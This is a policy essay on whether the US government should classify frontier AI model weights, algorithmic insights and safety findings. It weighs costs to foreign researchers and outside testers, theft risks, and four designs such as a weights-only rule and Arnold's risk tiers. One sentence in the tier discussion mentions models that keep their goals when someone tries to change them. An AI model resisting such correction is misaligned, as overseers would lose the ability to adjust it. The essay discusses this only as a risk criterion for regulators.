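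Past experience suggests that such groups grow, as the Pentagon's list of people authorised to handle code materials did before 1975. But most agencies would want to use AI models rather than learn how to train them, so the number of outsiders who knew the insights might stay modest if officials enforced need-to-know. A company could also use its own access lists to cut the number of readers from 2,000 to 300, without involving any agency.

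Few people need to read a weights file, but each data centre or secure network that holds a copy needs its own trusted staff. Findings are the hardest to confine, because many are useful only if they reach people who can act on them. If testers find a flaw in hospital software, classifying it would either delay the repair or force the government to give security clearances to engineers at the companies that must fix it.

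The table lists these judgements. "Strong" means the mechanism behind a claim would probably operate, not that anyone has measured how much harm it would do.

| | Weights | Algorithmic insights | Research findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Weak: few files and few doubtful judgements | Strong: millions of markings, under guides that age quickly | Mixed: a few dangerous results among many routine ones |
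| Respect | Weak, until an equally capable model is public | Strong: researchers can see when a secret is already out | Mixed: staff would guard software flaws but might leak safety failures |
| Spread | Moderate: few readers, but every copy needs guarding | Mixed: access might narrow at first and widen later | Strong: many results are useless unless people share them |

### What research and outside scrutiny would lose

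Only US citizens can get American security clearances, with rare and limited exceptions. Many AI researchers are not US citizens, so a company whose core methods became classified would have to move them to other work or lose them. Naturalised citizens can apply, but having close relatives abroad may lengthen the investigation.

It is hard to say how many people this would affect. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that Anthropic received 219 approvals for H-1B skilled-worker visas between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. That figure leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, and it may include people who have left. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, reports that the company called talent "one of our most important advantages" in its October filing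 and warned investors that limits on immigration could hurt recruitment. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning does not show how large the loss would be.

The June export-control order briefly tested a rule of this kind, because it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted those employees for Mythos 5, the less restricted model, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026). Officials may have given way to commercial pressure or become less worried about the danger, but in either case they quickly allowed access that a citizens-only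 rule would forbid.

Rules meant to protect university research have drawn a similar complaint. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists says that current efforts are costly and exclude talented researchers with global connections. It recommends concentrating on risky technologies and better protecting private companies, which produce most sensitive technology. It therefore supports stronger security at AI companies, but not broad restrictions on who may work there.

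Even people who qualify for a clearance have to wait for it. During a six-month wait, the computing power needed for a given result would fall by about 40 percent at the pace seen from 2012 to 2023. The government can grant interim clearances, but that lets people in before investigators have finished. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for cleared staff only at their highest security level, but warn that a company would have to start building such a workforce long before it needed one.

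Outside testers would face the same barrier. According to Anthropic's statement, the British government's AI Security Institute and several private organisations took part in thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's release. If the model had been an official secret, the private testers would have needed clearances, and sharing it with the British institute would have required an agreement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing models stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

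Safety research is also less useful if only one developer can use it. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that when a company keeps its safety work internal, other teams duplicate it, and rivals may build more powerful models without the protection it offers. The article is about companies that withhold results for reasons such as publicity or marketing, not classification, so wholesale classification would further close a field that is already partly closed. A company can still decide to publish within days, but a classified paper would need an official to release it.

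Officials could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. Obama's order forbids this, but the rule is hard to enforce when a result is both embarrassing and useful to an enemy. The Pentagon's long secrecy about leaking chemical-protection masks was one such case. A test showing that a military AI system was easy to fool would raise the same problem.

The risk is greater if the agency that classifies the result also buys the model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) describes the concern of Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently joined OpenAI, that the testing of leading models is moving from civilian standards bodies to security agencies, which can be both regulator and customer. The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems for fiscal year 2027. OpenAI sells such systems and has an interest in who regulates them,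 but the conflict Ball describes is real.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the broader complaint that decisions about who may use the best models are quietly moving out of open politics. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". If the government classified the tests, the public would have little except faith to rely on.

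Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, was more optimistic in CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* in 2025. She argued that the government can protect companies' trade secrets while monitoring what they build. This is plausible, because cleared officials can read classified results. They also have much to monitor, since the America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best models known only to companies' own staff were about two months ahead of public ones. But official monitoring would not replace outside scrutiny if the officials had their own reasons to keep quiet about a failure.

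### Theft, speed and insecure computers

Supporters of classification reply that theft would do more harm than any of this. One of them, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, has also written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he argued that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months, so every delay leaves valuable research exposed. He cited a report by the firm Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. It also described a way to reconstruct the design of a small model from the electricity its hardware used.

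Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would force a reckless race. If he is right, slower research could be safer as well as more secure, provided rivals did not catch up on their own.

The two sides disagree about how much leaks now and how much strict secrecy would slow research, and a rough calculation shows why both matter. Suppose a country's lead grows in proportion to its research speed multiplied by the share of its new methods that do not leak. If half leak now and strict secrecy would cut that to a tenth, the lead would grow faster under secrecy as long as research kept more than about 56 percent of its speed, because 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. If only a fifth leak now, research would have to keep at least 89 percent of its speed. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of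 the current leak rate. The calculation also leaves out what everyone at home would lose from slower progress.

The case for classifying AI also depends on the time horizon. In his 1989 essay "The Weapon of Openness", the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that the long-run costs of secrecy about contested technologies outweigh the benefits, and that more open societies therefore end up with better technology. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* examines the essay critically. Someone could accept Kantrowitz's conclusion and still want secrecy for AI if they expected the contest to be decided within a few years.

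Secrecy about a single result has sometimes mattered a great deal. Mark and Scher quote Arvin Quist's history of classification on a measurement that physicists in America withheld from publication in 1940. The measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The German project had other problems, so this mistake may not have been decisive, but the case is still a good example of useful secrecy about an insight. The physicists understood the importance of that one paper, so the case is better evidence for narrow secrecy than for classifying a whole field.

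The threat of theft is also a better argument for security than for classification. The Moynihan Commission pointed out that classifying a file does not repair the computer that holds it. A classified AI project could move its research to isolated networks, but a company that sells access to a model has to keep copies running in data centres that customers can reach. The government could also declare AI research secret long before anyone had built the secure buildings and networks to hold it. Until they were built, staff would face the paperwork and legal risk of classification with little added protection against theft.

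Clearing thousands of AI researchers would also create a new set of sensitive files that could be stolen. Applicants disclose their debts, foreign relatives and past troubles, and hackers have already taken 22 million clearance files from the government. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a similar theft which researchers to approach and how to pressure them.

Still, government has abilities that companies lack. Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who said that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. This is one person's estimate, but it fits RAND's view that the highest levels of protection may need official help. The government can provide that help without classifying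 anything, as it offered to do in June.

### Four designs

Congress could copy the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher describe a scheme in which agencies would classify sensitive AI research, even when it was done outside government, and researchers could publish only after officials declassified it. They call this a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI, though they do not say it should come first. The scheme would avoid the inconsistency that auditors keep finding, because nobody would have to decide which methods to classify. It would also cover insights whose importance nobody had yet recognised.

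This design would repeat nearly every other failure. It would produce the most derivative markings, exclude the most foreign researchers and outside testers, and probably be the hardest to undo, since nuclear information is still born classified after 80 years. Mark and Scher themselves warn that agencies' slow rulemaking will not keep up with improvements in algorithms. A ban on publishing would also have to survive a court challenge.

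Under a weights-only design, the government would classify the weight files of the most dangerous models and leave ideas unclassified. This would avoid most doubtful judgements about what to classify, and researchers could still publish, change jobs and work with foreign colleagues. It would also be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing ideas.

Its main gap is that it would not protect insights, which Aschenbrenner considers more urgent. It could also be awkward for any model the public uses, because every data centre running the model would need cleared staff and guards. The classification guide would also have to state that the model's ordinary answers were not secret, or each customer's conversation might count as a derivative document. The spread claim would still apply if agencies copied the weights to many networks.

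Arnold proposed sorting AI models into three tiers by risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated, with minimal public disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be transparent about them and evaluate their safety, while the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive parts such as weights and new architectures. A new classification system would make high-risk models and the methods of building them state secrets, and staff would need clearances. The proposal resembles the National Research Council's advice to build high fences around narrow areas, and it would spare most AI research from secrecy.

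The weak point is the boundary between tiers. Arnold would set it using factors such as a model's capacity for strategic planning, or whether it keeps its goals when someone tries to change them. Experts could easily disagree about these factors, and officials' lopsided incentives would push doubtful cases into the higher tier. As models improved, more of them would also reach the top tier unless officials kept moving the boundary.

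Expiry dates, which Arnold did not propose, would address the build-up of old secrets. In the example of 5 million markings a year, the ten-year default in Obama's order would eventually leave about 50 million documents classified, while an 18-month limit would leave 7.5 million. A method that doubles efficiency is worth about eight months of average progress, so 18 months would cover most of its advantage. A few methods with lasting value would need longer. The Seitz task force thought that even tightly controlled technical information stayed secret for only about five years. The limit would fail if officials could renew it routinely, so a named official should have to give a specific reason for each renewal.

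Without classification, a company can protect each kind of secret differently, for example by guarding its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues). It can also hire foreigners, change its rules in a week, and drop a restriction as soon as a competitor publishes the same idea. Companies are already strengthening their defences. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and quotes the head of the security firm Strider as saying that foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

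This design avoids security clearances and legally binding classification, but companies can also keep too much secret. AI Frontiers points out that a developer has a strong incentive to use its best model internally rather than sell competitors access to it. Outsiders cannot appeal a company's decision to withhold a safety result.

Security would also vary between companies, and a thief needs to succeed at only one. If five companies each had a 20 percent chance of having the same method stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 67 percent. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a common minimum security standard, and could also require companies to publish serious safety failures, without classifying anything.
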